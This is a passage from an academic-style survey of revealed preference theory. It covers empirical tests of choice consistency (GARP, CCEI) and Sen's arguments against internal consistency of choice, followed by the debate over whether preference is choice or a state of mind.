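Students may be unusually good at such tasks. In a study that Choi, Kariv and colleagues published in 2014, 1,182 adults from the CentERpanel, a large panel of Dutch households, each chose from 25 budget lines. Their average CCEI was 0.881, compared with 0.937 for the students in the 2007 experiment, according to *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Better educated and richer people scored higher. People who scored one standard deviation higher lived in households with 15–19% more wealth, after the researchers allowed for income, education and several other differences.

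GARP violations are also common but small in supermarket data. Echenique, Lee and Shum analysed the grocery purchases of 494 households in 2011 and found that 396 violated GARP, but the average CCEI was 0.976.

Chen and colleagues gave each of 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain 22 choices between risky payoffs, and examined the same customers' purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months. The average CCEI was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. Both were far higher than the scores of simulated shoppers who picked points at random from the same budget lines.

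The two settings differ more under a stricter test. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's spending shares for the two goods among that person's own budgets 10,000 times. They counted someone as an approximate maximizer if fewer than 5% of the shuffled records had a higher CCEI than the real one. In the experiment 77% of people qualified, but in the shop only 23% did. People seldom spend their whole food budget on meat or on vegetables, so even a shuffled record contains few of the extreme purchases that produce large violations. A CCEI of 0.946 in the shop is therefore weak evidence that a shopper responds to prices as utility maximization requires.

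Pass rates tend to fall as the number of choices rises:

| Study | Choices per person | Share who pass GARP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Février and Visser, products | 5 | 71% |
| Andreoni and Miller, sharing money | 8 or 11 | 90% |
| Berry and colleagues, undergraduates | 11 | 65% |
| Chen and colleagues, risky payoffs | 22 | 28% |
| Chen and colleagues, supermarket | 24 | 16% |
| Echenique and colleagues, supermarket | 26 | 20% |
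| Dembo and colleagues, unknown odds | 50 | 13% |

The table shows that data can count against utility maximization, contrary to the complaint that none could. With 50 choices, 87% of people made choices that no increasing utility function fits. A longer series of choices gives people more chances to contradict themselves, and the studies differ in many other ways, so the table doesn't show that people are more rational when they share money than when they gamble.

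### Rats, pigeons and monkeys

John Kagel, Battalio and colleagues (1975) gave rats a fixed number of lever presses a day to spend on root beer and Collins mix, a sweet lemon drink. The experimenters set each drink's price by varying how much of it a press delivered. When they raised the price of one drink, they also gave the rats enough extra presses to get their old mixture. The rats then chose less of the drink whose price had risen, as WARP requires. Later experiments used pigeons. Sippel notes that the researchers could not rule out changes in the animals' tastes over time.

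The experiment shows that rats respond to prices in the expected direction, but so would Becker's imaginary consumers, who pick at random from their budget lines. They would buy less of a drink, on average, when its price rose, because the higher price removes the bundles that contain the most of it. The result therefore shows much less than a test with 50 crossing budgets would.

Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos (2006) taught capuchin monkeys to trade tokens for food. When one food became cheaper and the monkeys' budget was adjusted so that they could still just afford their old mixture, they bought more of the cheaper food. The monkeys then chose between two traders. One showed one piece of apple and half of the time added a second, while the other showed two pieces and half of the time took one away. Both traders delivered one or two pieces with equal probability,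 but the monkeys chose the first in 71% of trades.

This preference is consistent with utility maximization, because a monkey that cares only about how much apple it eats should be indifferent between the traders and could choose either one any number of times. But utility maximization doesn't explain the preference. The researchers' explanation was that monkeys, like people, dislike losses, and that a monkey judges the apple it receives against the apple it first saw.

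### Where to draw the line

Nearly everyone in the longer experiments commits at least one violation, so researchers often accept anyone with a high enough CCEI as rational. Varian suggested a cut-off of 0.95, which echoes the 5% significance level used in statistics. Only three of Andreoni and Miller's 176 subjects failed by that standard.

The choice of cut-off can determine whether an economist concludes from the same data that most people are irrational or that almost everyone is rational. Only 13% of Dembo and colleagues' 154 subjects satisfy GARP exactly. With a cut-off of 0.95, between half and three-quarters pass. At least three-quarters pass with a cut-off of 0.9, and at least 95% with 0.8.

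In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique argues that it is hard to tell whether a score of 0.8 on the index (CCEI) is good or bad. Scores are also hard to compare across people. Suppose Alice spends a tenth of her budget on one of two goods in nine periods out of ten, and nine-tenths of it on that good in the other period. Bob alternates between the same two splits every period. At the prices in Echenique's example, both have a CCEI of 0.8, because the index depends only on the worst conflict between choices and not on how often it occurs. The Houtman–Maks measure distinguishes them, since making the remaining choices consistent requires dropping one of Alice's ten purchases but five of Bob's. Echenique adds that a rise from 0.5 to 0.55 may reflect a very different change in behaviour from a rise from 0.8 to 0.85, which is a problem for any study that treats the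 two as equal.

A critic might say that the cut-off is another way for the theory to escape refutation. It does replace the original hypothesis with a weaker one, that people come within some percentage of maximizing utility. But the weaker hypothesis still rules out some behaviour, and the economist can calculate how much. On Varian's two budgets, a shopper who chooses at random has the following chance of falling below each cut-off:

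| Cut-off | One trip on each budget | Ten trips on each budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% | 97% |
| 0.95 | 9% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 80% |

A lower cut-off makes the test less powerful, but observing more choices can make up for this. With ten trips on each budget and a cut-off of 0.8, the test still rejects four out of five shoppers who choose at random.

The theory escapes refutation only if economists choose the cut-off after seeing the scores, or don't check how random shoppers would have scored. An economist who chose 0.95 beforehand would have to call between a quarter and half of Dembo and colleagues' subjects inconsistent. But I know of no argument for 0.95 over 0.93 or 0.97. Paweł Dziewulski has suggested that the gap between a person's score and 1 reflects an inability to tell similar bundles apart. If so, researchers could measure that ability separately and use it to set the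 cut-off, which would be better than relying on a convention.

### Whether the score belongs to the person

Choi and colleagues proposed consistency as a measure of decision quality because it doesn't require the researcher to know what people want. The link between consistency and wealth is interesting mainly if the CCEI measures a lasting trait, which should produce similar scores on different occasions.

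Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, found that the CCEI is only moderately reliable. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people, with 0.75 as the minimum for good reliability. In their main experiment, 148 people divided imaginary money between themselves and their best friend on 40 budgets, then repeated the task. The reliability of the CCEI was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on how the screen presented the choices. For the 97 people who returned about five months later, reliability between the two sessions was 0.51. Nitsch and colleagues also split each person's choices in older data sets in half and compared the scores for the two halves. Reliability was 0.26 for the 2007 students, 0.50 for the Dutch panel and 0.41 for the subjects with unknown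 odds.

Letting people revise some of their choices made them neither more consistent nor more reliable, which suggests that careless mistakes don't explain why their rankings changed between tests. Nitsch and colleagues think a likelier explanation is that most people are about equally consistent, so small fluctuations are enough to change their ranking. In their data, the average score of the whole group predicted a person's next score about twice as well as that person's own previous score did. This makes it hard to rank people by rationality, but it favors the theory, because it means that most people come fairly close to maximizing utility.

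The CCEI also has the problem that it depends on the worst violation, so one slip can determine the score. *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency* describes an experiment in which people's CCEIs on two sets of choices had a correlation of −0.03. The correlation for the Houtman–Maks measure was higher, at 0.30, but still low.

Scores are even less correlated across settings. Chen and colleagues found essentially no correlation between customers' scores in the experiment and their scores in the supermarket. In a second experiment, 302 other customers chose between risky payoffs, shared money with someone else, and divided a food budget between ham and tomatoes. The correlations between scores on these tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. Within the supermarket, the correlations between scores in different years were only 0.11 to 0.19.

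This doesn't refute the Dutch result, because random error in a score usually weakens its measured correlation with wealth. But it casts doubt on the idea that wealthier people are more rational in general. The Dutch test may partly measure how well people cope with an unfamiliar task on a screen, an ability that could help them with a pension form but not with buying vegetables.

### Consistent without being selfish or wise

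People with very different motives can make highly consistent choices. Just under a quarter of Andreoni and Miller's subjects were perfectly selfish. When Nitsch and colleagues asked their 148 subjects how they had decided, 43% said they tried to share fairly, 29% said they tried to make the total payout as large as possible, and 17% said they favoured themselves. In that study, the money was imaginary and the other person was a friend, so generosity cost nothing, but Andreoni and Miller's subjects gave up real money.

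Simple habits can also produce perfect or nearly perfect scores. One of Dembo and colleagues' subjects almost always put everything into the cheapest of the three assets and had a CCEI of 1. Another spent a third of the budget on each asset whatever the prices, and also scored 1. A third bought nearly equal amounts of all three and scored 0.994. Each habit maximizes some utility function. Splitting the budget equally, for instance, maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the three payoffs. But none of these people had to work out a maximum, and their choices alone can't show whether they tried to.

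Passing GARP also doesn't show that someone chose well. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely, and someone always bets the whole budget on the first, even when a bet on the second costs half as much. This person is consistent, but could have had the same chance of winning twice as much money. Dembo and colleagues tested for mistakes of this kind. To pass, subjects had to treat the two outcomes with unknown odds alike, and to prefer a two-thirds chance of the larger of two payoffs to a one-third chance of it. Of the 20 people who had passed GARP, only one also passed this test.

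## Choices that depend on the menu: Sen's case against internal consistency

People can pass a GARP test and still choose badly, and they can have good reasons for choices that look inconsistent. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further and called the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused". He argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing something besides the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. The usual reply is that his examples describe the options badly and that a better description removes the inconsistency.

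### Choices are not statements

Sen's examples all violate condition alpha, one of the weakest consistency conditions, because removing an option that the person did not pick changes what they pick:

- from {x, y}, the person picks x
- from {x, y, z}, the person picks y

Saying both "it is raining" and "it is not raining" is a contradiction whatever the speaker's aim, but picking an option does not assert anything. Picking x from the pair and y from the three would conflict if the first choice meant "x is better than y" and the second meant "y is better than x". This reading assumes something about why the person chose, and Sen looked for situations in which the assumption is false.

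In Sen's best-known example, a dinner guest would like the one apple left in the fruit basket but takes nothing, because it is rude to take the last one. If the basket had held two apples, the guest would have taken one. Let x be taking nothing, y taking one apple and z taking the other. The guest picks x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}, which violates both alpha and WARP. But both choices make sense for someone who wants an apple and also wants to be polite.

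Sen (2012), in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, a chapter first published in 1995, asks the same question about many conditions, including SARP and the independence condition that expected utility theory relies on. He accepts that economists have practical reasons for using such conditions, but thinks that any defence of them has to mention something outside the choices. He also thinks that formal work can continue without them. The 1993 paper proves a version of Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no way of combining individual rankings into a social choice meets a few mild conditions, and it does so without requiring the social choices to be consistent with one another.

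### Menus that change the criterion

The guest never takes the last fruit of its kind, a rule that cannot be stated without mentioning what else is in the basket. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this a menu-dependent criterion.

Another example comes from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who in 1957 described an arbitrator who considers how far each party falls short of the most it could have had. Suppose two people must divide 100 dollars and the arbitrator tries to make their shortfalls equal. If any division is possible, the arbitrator chooses 50–50, which leaves each person 50 short. If the first person can receive at most 50, a 50–50 split would give that person the maximum and leave the second 50 short, so the arbitrator chooses 25–75, which leaves each of them 25 short. The 50–50 split is available on both menus, but the arbitrator chooses it only from the larger one. This violates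 alpha, although the arbitrator applied the same clear principle both times.

Sen also describes a person who fasts when plenty of food is available but eats when there is only a meagre portion, because going without is less clearly a fast when there is no proper meal to refuse. In a similar case from 1997, someone reads the government's newspaper when a dissident one is also on sale, but reads nothing once the government has banned the dissident paper. In both cases the person cares about what they are turning down, or about who has narrowed the menu.

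### Menus that carry information

In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and the person would rather go than stay at home. The acquaintance then offers cocaine as well, and the person stays at home. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain this by separating the items on the menu from the outcomes the person cares about. The person ranks the outcomes as follows, from best to worst:

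1. tea in a house without cocaine
2. staying at home
3. tea in a house with cocaine
4. taking cocaine

The person ranks the outcomes the same way in both choices. When the choice is between tea and home, accepting tea could lead to the first outcome or the third, and the person thinks the risk worth taking. Once cocaine is also offered, accepting tea is certain to lead to the third outcome, which is worse than staying at home.

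Luce and Raiffa's diner switches from salmon to steak on hearing that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs. The diner detests both dishes but takes them as a sign that the cook can prepare a good steak. Suppose a good steak is worth 10 to the diner, salmon 6 and a bad steak 0. If the diner thinks there is an even chance that the steak will be good, its expected utility is 5, so salmon is better. If the extra dishes raise that chance to 90%, the steak's expected utility rises to 9 and it becomes the better order, even though the diner's tastes have not changed.

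Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish these cases from the apple case because here the person's concern can be stated without mentioning the menu. The diner wants good steak, and after tasting the steak would no longer care whether snails were on the menu. The dinner guest would still need to count the apples, however well informed. Cases where the menu conveys information are therefore less of a problem for standard theory, which already allows the value of a gamble to change with its odds.

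A record of choices may not show which kind of case it is. Kalai and colleagues mention two people who always take the second item in a ranking. One takes the second-largest slice of cake so as not to look greedy, and the other takes the second-cheapest wine on the list for fear that the cheapest is undrinkable. Their choices follow the same pattern, but an honest wine merchant could change only the second person's behaviour.

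In *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, a close reading of Sen's examples, Baccelli (2013) doubts that the tea case violates alpha. If the acquaintance had offered the cocaine first and then withdrawn it, the person would have stayed at home both times, because they would still not want the company of a cocaine user. The violation appears only when the smaller menu comes first. A choice function doesn't represent the order in which menus are offered, so Baccelli thinks it should describe what people would choose after learning everything they can from the menus.

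This works for one person who sees every menu, but Baccelli grants that it has a drawback, because one can also treat each menu as a separate hypothetical situation. Two people with the same tastes and beliefs, each invited by a different acquaintance, could see one menu each and choose as Sen describes. An economist who combined their choices would find the violation again, though neither person would have anything to revise.

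### When choosing is part of the outcome

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen asked whether people like the polite guest are still maximizing something. He imagined a guest who arrives at a garden party and can see which chair is the most comfortable. The guest would be delighted if the host insisted on that chair, but will not rush to take it, and settles for another. Rushing would get the guest the same chair as the host's insistence, so the guest must care how they get it. Sen distinguished the culmination outcome, which is who sits where, from the comprehensive outcome, which also includes who did the choosing. The guest may be maximizing over comprehensive outcomes while appearing not to maximize comfort.

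The same guest can violate alpha. Suppose the seats, from most to least comfortable, are an armchair, a deckchair and a stool, and the guest never takes the most comfortable one. With all three free, the guest takes the deckchair. If someone removes the armchair, the deckchair becomes the greedy choice, so the guest takes the stool.

Sen also considered people who limit themselves before they choose. From a menu S, the person first sets aside the options that their principles forbid, which leaves a permitted set K(S). They then pick a permitted option that no other permitted option beats. Sen showed that such a person chooses as if they were maximizing a preference over the whole menu:

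1. Keep the person's own ranking of the permitted options.
2. Place every forbidden option below all the permitted ones.
3. No forbidden option can now come top, so the unbeaten options on the whole menu are exactly those the person would have picked from K(S).

If a person's principles forbid the same things on every menu, as a vegetarian's do, one such ranking covers all their choices. The dinner guest needs a different ranking for each menu, because taking an apple has to rank above taking nothing when the basket holds two apples and below it when the basket holds one.

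The theorem lets us describe principled behaviour as maximization, but an "as if" preference may be nothing like what the person wants. The guest's "as if" ranking puts taking nothing above taking the last apple, although the guest would enjoy the apple and would be pleased if the host insisted on it. Someone who dislikes apples could have the same ranking on that menu, but would not be pleased if the host insisted.

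### Better descriptions

In *Choosing and Describing*, Neumann (2007) argues that Sen's cases depend on leaving out features crucial to the choice. If the options are "the last apple" and "an apple from a basket of several", the guest never chooses the same thing in one case and refuses it in the other. Neumann adds that the new descriptions contain only the facts the guest needs to apply the rule, such as whether an apple is the last one in the basket, so they do not introduce norms into the act of choice.

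The limiting case of this method tags every option with its whole menu, which lets any choices at all pass. Bhattacharyya and colleagues stop short of that by using an equivalence relation for each option to record which changes of menu matter. For the guest, taking an apple from a basket of two is the same act as taking one from a basket of five, but not the same as taking the only one. This gives three options, which the guest can rank:

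- an apple, with others left
- nothing
- the last apple

The ranking accounts for both of Sen's choices and still rules out some combinations of choices. A guest who took an apple from a basket of two but nothing from a basket of five would violate alpha even under the new description. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that this kind of redescription can remove a violation but never create one.

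The relation depends on facts, not on how well an act satisfies a norm. Suppose taking the last pear is as rude as taking one of many pears after the hostess has said that she grew the apples herself. Bhattacharyya and colleagues still count the two acts as different because different facts make them rude.

Bossert and Suzumura leave the options as they are and change what a choice reveals. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each with a menu and an option that the norm forbids choosing from that menu. A choice then reveals a preference only over the other permitted options. When the guest leaves the last apple, the choice doesn't reveal whether the guest prefers an apple to nothing, because the norm forbade taking the apple. When the guest takes one of two apples, the choice does reveal that the guest prefers an apple to nothing, so the two choices no longer conflict.

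Bossert and Suzumura adapt Marcel Richter's congruence axiom to choices made under a norm that permits only some options. If chains of revealed preferences rank a permitted option at least as high as every other permitted option on its menu, the person must be willing to choose it. They prove that choices satisfy this condition exactly when some preference ordering accounts for them, given the norm. They conclude that revealed preference theory is compatible with Sen's criticism.

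The method improves on an earlier model by Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner, in which people pass over the option they themselves rank as the single best. Bossert and Suzumura object that this misdescribes politeness. If the basket holds one apple and one orange, a guest who prefers apples has no reason to take the orange when everyone else at the table may prefer oranges.

But the method also assumes that people never break the norm. Bhattacharyya and colleagues imagine someone who adores mangoes and has not eaten one for five years. This person might take the last mango but still leave the last pear, because a strong enough desire can outweigh politeness. Their own framework can handle this, because it ranks "the last mango" alongside the other options and rules none of them out. It also handles the arbitrator's case better, since large shortfalls count against a settlement without ruling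 it out.

### Who decides when two options are the same

Each of these methods can fit any choices whatever if nothing limits its use:

| Method | How it could fit any choices | What would prevent this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redescribed options | Treat every option as new on every menu | Knowing which features of the menu the person cares about |
| Norms | Suppose that a norm forbids everything the person did not pick | Knowing which norms the person follows |
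| Self-imposed limits | Suppose that the person permits only what they picked | Knowing the person's principles |
| Several rankings | Use a different ranking for every menu | Allowing only a few rankings |

Bossert and Suzumura, for example, allow almost any list of forbidden choices that leaves something permitted on every menu. This makes the framework general, but its content comes from the economist's knowledge of the norm. Someone who wrote the list after seeing the choices could explain even a guest who picked fruit at random.

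This leaves a defender of internal consistency with a dilemma. If people may redescribe options without limit, alpha rules nothing out. If there is a limit, someone has to decide whether "the last apple" may count as a separate option while "an apple on a Tuesday" may not. The natural reason is that the guest cares about manners and not about the day of the week, which is the kind of information Sen said was necessary.

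Neumann's reply does not escape the dilemma, because the describer needs the norm to choose which facts to include, even if the description leaves it out. "The last apple" states a fact, but so do "the apple nearest the window" and "the apple that was third from the left before someone moved the basket." Neumann includes the features relevant to the decision, and only the guest's rule makes the number of apples relevant and the window irrelevant.

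Bhattacharyya and colleagues draw the same conclusion about their own framework. A theorist can apply it to the apple case only after learning what norm the guest follows. They therefore reject Bossert and Suzumura's claim to have built a bridge between Sen and the standard theory. Economists usually don't judge people's goals and ask only whether their choices are coherent given those goals. But choices that are coherent given one set of goals may be incoherent given another, so economists can't answer even this question from the choices alone. Starting from preferences doesn't avoid the problem, because one has to say what the options are before asking whether preferences over them are transitive.

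Counting the rankings needed to explain someone's choices requires no knowledge of what they want, but the count can be the same for people who choose for different reasons. Kalai and colleagues explain the diner's orders with only two rankings, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. They also describe a person who is as moral as possible until morality becomes too costly, and then does whatever is best for themselves. Suppose this person insists on keeping at least half of 100 dollars. Asked to give 0 or 20, they give 20. Asked to give 0, 20 or 90, they give 0 because the most generous option costs too much. These choices also violate alpha, and two rankings are enough to explain them.

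The diner has an excellent reason to switch, while the donor's behaviour is hard to defend, since giving 20 was still possible and affordable. Yet explaining their choices takes the same number of rankings in both cases, so a limit on that number cannot show whether a person chose reasonably, though it may be good enough for prediction. Kalai and colleagues agree with Sen that if the description of the options leaves out people's motives or values, economists should correct the model, whether or not the choices violate alpha.

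### What it is rational to care about

The most explicit limit is John Broome's rule that outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. His example in *Weighing Goods* (1991) is Maurice, who has a cycle of preferences:

- He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him.
- He prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him.
- He prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly.

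Maurice can remove the cycle by saying that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different option from staying at home after turning down Rome. Under Broome's rule, they are different options, and Maurice is consistent, if it is rational to care about having been a coward. Otherwise, staying at home is a single option and his preferences are irrational.

Broome used this against a popular view, inspired by David Hume, that rationality requires consistency but doesn't restrict what people should want. If it can be rational to care about any difference, Maurice can always split an option in two, and the consistency requirement doesn't constrain his preferences. Anyone who wants the requirement to constrain preferences must therefore accept that some differences are not worth caring about.

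A follower of Hume can reasonably answer by treating outcomes as different whenever the person cares about the difference, whether or not they should. Hudík's *When x Becomes x′* develops an account along these lines, in which two options are the same for someone if they match in every characteristic that the person pays attention to. A packet of butter is much the same the day before its expiry date and the day after, but many shoppers treat it as two different things. An observer may therefore draw more or fewer distinctions between options than the chooser does.

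On this account, the economist has to find out whether cowardice matters to Maurice, and no expert has to rule on whether it should. The disputed choices cannot settle the question, but other evidence could help. Maurice might say that he hates to look cowardly, or keep accepting dares he would rather refuse. If he did neither, the story about cowardice would look like an excuse. Broome and the follower of Hume disagree about whether the limit should come from reason or from psychology, but Sen's conclusion holds either way, because both rely on more than the pattern of choices.

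### How much of Sen's argument survives

Baccelli doubts the claim that no formal condition on choices, not even alpha, holds for every rational person. But Baccelli accepts a claim easily confused with this one, that such a condition binds people only given some assumption about their preferences.

The doubt arises because each of Sen's choosers seems to satisfy alpha once the options are described the way the chooser thinks of them. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake violates alpha if the options are particular slices, but picks the same option every time if the options are ranks, such as "the largest" and "the second largest". Alpha still rules out some choices of rank, since a person who took the third-largest slice of three but the second-largest of four would violate it. On Baccelli's reading, the person who fasts cares which menu they face, and would consistently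 prefer one that includes a proper meal they can refuse.

This pattern is plausible, but it only weakly supports alpha as a universal law of rational choice. Any choices satisfy alpha under some description, so one could always be found for each of Sen's examples. Baccelli's descriptions are convincing because they fit the stories Sen told about why these people chose as they did. Without those stories, nobody would have known whether to describe cake by size or by rank.

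For the second claim, Baccelli gives each of Sen's choosers a twin who has the same beliefs and makes the same choices, but lacks the motive. The polite guest's twin likes apples and does not care about manners, yet leaves the only apple in the basket and takes one when there are two. The twin's choices make no sense, and the guest's identical choices are coherent only because the guest wants to be polite.

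Baccelli concludes that defenders of purely internal consistency cannot answer Sen's examples without giving up their position. The theorems of revealed preference theory require alpha to hold generally, and the only way to protect it from the examples is to describe the options by what people care about, which means making assumptions about preferences before any test begins. An economist who lists "an apple" as a single option, whatever else is in the basket, has already assumed that the guest does not mind taking the last one.

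## Whether preference is choice or a state of mind

Some economists who say that a person prefers one option to another mean only that the person chooses the first, or would choose it, when both are available. Others mean that the person is in a state of mind that leads to the choice. If preferring is just choosing, then "people choose what they prefer" means that people choose what they choose. On this view, the claim that someone's choices fit a preference ordering can still be false, but it only describes the pattern of those choices and doesn't explain why the person made them.

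### One word for choice and welfare

In 1949 the economist Ian Little claimed that one could explain consistent behaviour without referring to anything except behaviour. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, replied that the point of studying revealed preference is that choices reveal something, namely preferences that people already have. If so, choices can also mislead. Sen's main example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police question two prisoners separately and each decides whether to confess. The table gives one prisoner's sentence:

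| | The other stays silent | The other confesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay silent | 2 years | 20 years |
| Confess | 0 years | 10 years |

In the prisoner's dilemma, confessing shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the other does, but each serves ten years if both confess and two if both stay silent. Suppose each would be happiest with the shortest sentence for himself, but stays silent because he thinks it wrong to betray his partner and trusts his partner to do the same. An economist who equates preference with choice must conclude that each prisoner prefers two years in prison to going free by confessing. Sen thought it more accurate to say that they would rather go free but follow a rule against acting on that preference, and that the rule leaves both of them better off.

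The game theorist Ken Binmore, who defends revealed preference, would say that prisoners who stay silent were never in a prisoner's dilemma, because the prison terms did not represent their preferences. This makes it true by definition that rational players confess in a prisoner's dilemma. Any prediction about real prisoners, or about students playing for money, then depends on a separate claim that they care only about their own prison terms or winnings.

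Sen took the argument further in *Rational Fools*, which distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Someone who acts to stop torture because hearing about it makes them feel sick acts from sympathy, while someone who feels no worse personally but makes a sacrifice to stop it because they think it wrong acts from commitment. Sympathy fits easily into a utility function, since another person's suffering lowers one's own welfare. Commitment means choosing an option one expects to be worse for oneself than an available alternative. In *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, Peacock (2019) finds two kinds of sympathy in the essay, a feeling about someone's situation and a motive for action, but agrees that commitment is the greater threat to the orthodox theory.

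Sen illustrates the difference with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, then complains when he takes the large one. Asked which he would have taken, the first boy says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since he got it. This is a good answer if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he would have enjoyed seeing his friend with the large one. It is a bad answer if he wanted the large apple and would have taken the small one only out of politeness. He would have made the same choice in both cases, but only in the second would it have left him worse off than taking the large apple.

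Sen complained that economists expect one preference ordering to describe a person's choices, interests, welfare and views about what ought to be done. He wrote that anyone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". People can also rank their own rankings, as smokers do when they wish they enjoyed smoking less. Sen thought economists should learn about such things by asking people, and he thought they had exaggerated the difficulties of doing so.

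Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that economists need only one concept of preference, a ranking of options that takes in everything the person considers relevant, including promises and moral principles. Preference in this sense is neither choice nor welfare. Abigail can prefer that the Republicans win the Senate even if she is sure the result will not affect her interests. In everyday speech, people might say that Bonnie preferred to go out but stayed at home because she had promised to babysit. Hausman thinks economists would say that, given the promise, she preferred to stay at home.

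This removes the ambiguity, but if preferences include every motive that affects choice, nobody can knowingly choose against them. Beck observes that it then becomes almost true by definition that people choose what they prefer. Treating preferences as states of mind therefore doesn't by itself keep the theory from being trivial. Hausman's theory gets its content from how people's preferences among actions depend on what they expect those actions to bring about.

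### What Romeo believed

Expectations are also central to Hausman's argument against defining preference as choice. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* uses the end of *Romeo and Juliet* as an example. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, when she has only drunk a potion that imitates death. He could have eloped with her. If people prefer whatever they choose, Romeo preferred death to eloping with Juliet, which is absurd.

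Suppose that eloping is worth 10 to Romeo, death 1 and life without Juliet 0, and that he thinks the probability that she is alive is p. Waiting has an expected utility of 10p, so he takes the poison if p is below 0.1. But a Romeo who knew that Juliet was alive, and would rather die than marry her, might also take the poison. An observer therefore can't infer Romeo's preference from his act without knowing what he believed, or his belief without knowing what he preferred.

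A defender of revealed preference can reply that "preference" is a technical term in economics and that Romeo preferred death in that technical sense. Hausman accepts that economists may define their terms as they like, but argues that their own work relies on a different concept. When Donald Trump won the 2016 election, shares in private prisons rose sharply because Hillary Clinton had proposed closing them. Economists explain the rise by investors' beliefs about future profits and their preference for higher returns. Investors cannot simply choose a higher return, so the preference in this explanation is not a choice.

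The problem also arises in applied work. One group of researchers took what Kenyan parents would pay to protect water sources and estimated from it what they would pay to protect their children from diarrhoea. Hausman points out that the estimate depends on what the parents believed caused diarrhoea. Parents who did not connect it with dirty water would pay little for clean water, however much they cared about their children.

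Choices can sometimes reveal beliefs too. If someone satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, an observer who offers enough bets can in principle work out both the person's probabilities and their utilities, though this requires a further assumption. Suppose someone is indifferent between a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry. They may think rain and dry weather are equally likely, or they may think rain has a probability of only 1/3 but money is worth twice as much when it rains, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. No bet on the weather can distinguish the two cases, because the value of each ticket depends only on the probability of that weather multiplied by the value of money in it. The observer has to assume that money is worth the same in both kinds of weather, or find out in some other way whether it is.

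Beliefs also matter for welfare. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) defends theories that link a person's welfare to informed preferences. Romeo's choice was uninformed, so it is a poor guide to what would have been good for him.

### Outcomes that nobody can choose between

Game theory raises a different difficulty, because players have preferences over outcomes that depend on what someone else does. Hausman models Darcy's first proposal to Elizabeth in *Pride and Prejudice* as a game with these utilities, where higher numbers mean better outcomes:

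| Outcome | Darcy | Elizabeth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Darcy proposes and Elizabeth accepts | 3 | 1 |
| Darcy does not propose | 2 | 2 |
| Darcy proposes and Elizabeth refuses | 1 | 3 |

Elizabeth's refusal reveals that she prefers refusing to accepting. But Darcy never chooses between her acceptance and her refusal, so no choice of his can reveal which he prefers. Without that preference, the game is not fully defined, and nobody can predict whether he will propose. An observer who ignored his beliefs might conclude that he preferred being refused to saying nothing, since he chose to propose and she refused.

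Binmore replies by defining preference by what people would choose if they had the chance. Hausman objects that hypothetical choices are no easier to observe than states of mind. They also depend on beliefs. Suppose King Charles had a blue button that kept the United States in NATO and a red one that took it out. To predict which button he would press, we would have to know what he thought the buttons did.

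The reply works better for some games than for others. If the outcomes are sums of money, an experimenter can offer a player the same sums outside the game and see which one the player takes. This would not work for Darcy, because he wants Elizabeth to accept him freely, and a button that forced her to accept would produce a different outcome. Darcy cares who does the choosing, as does Sen's guest, who would enjoy the best chair only if the host insisted on it.

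### The case for leaving psychology out

The boldest defence of the choice-based view is Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in it:

- Only people's choices can count as evidence for or against an economic theory.
- Two theories that imply the same choices are equivalent.
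- An economic theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximization of something.

Some economists wanted to use brain data to revise economic theory. Gul and Pesendorfer replied that such data cannot refute standard models, because the models contain no claims about the brain. If a model correctly predicts how much bread a shopper buys at each price, a scan showing that the shopper agonized over the decision does not contradict it.

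In 2016 Christopher Clarke defended the more modest view that a statement about someone's preferences is shorthand for a statement about what they choose in particular circumstances, but that economists who accept this can still use other kinds of evidence. In 2020 he argued that the opposing view, that preferences are mental states, is less different than it seems. If a mental state is defined by what it makes people do in various circumstances, claims about the state may amount to claims about what people choose in those circumstances. According to Beck, Clarke also thinks that everyday desires are too vague to define precisely by their effects. For example, it is hard to list what a desire for "the government" to do more about climate change makes people do.

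Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of Hausman's argument. Economists need to know what people believe in order to describe their options, but can then go on treating preference as choice. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi in the belief that it is avocado, the economist should record that Sam chose avocado. Beck sets out Thoma's two conditions for describing options:

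1. The description must fit what the person believes about the options, provided those beliefs are consistent.
2. The description must include any feature that would change what the person chooses, depending on whether the person believed it was present.

Economists who follow these rules don't have to say what motivates anyone. Thoma argues that this keeps economics separate from psychology, avoids relying on doubtful accounts of how people decide, and lets the theory cover people who decide in very different ways.

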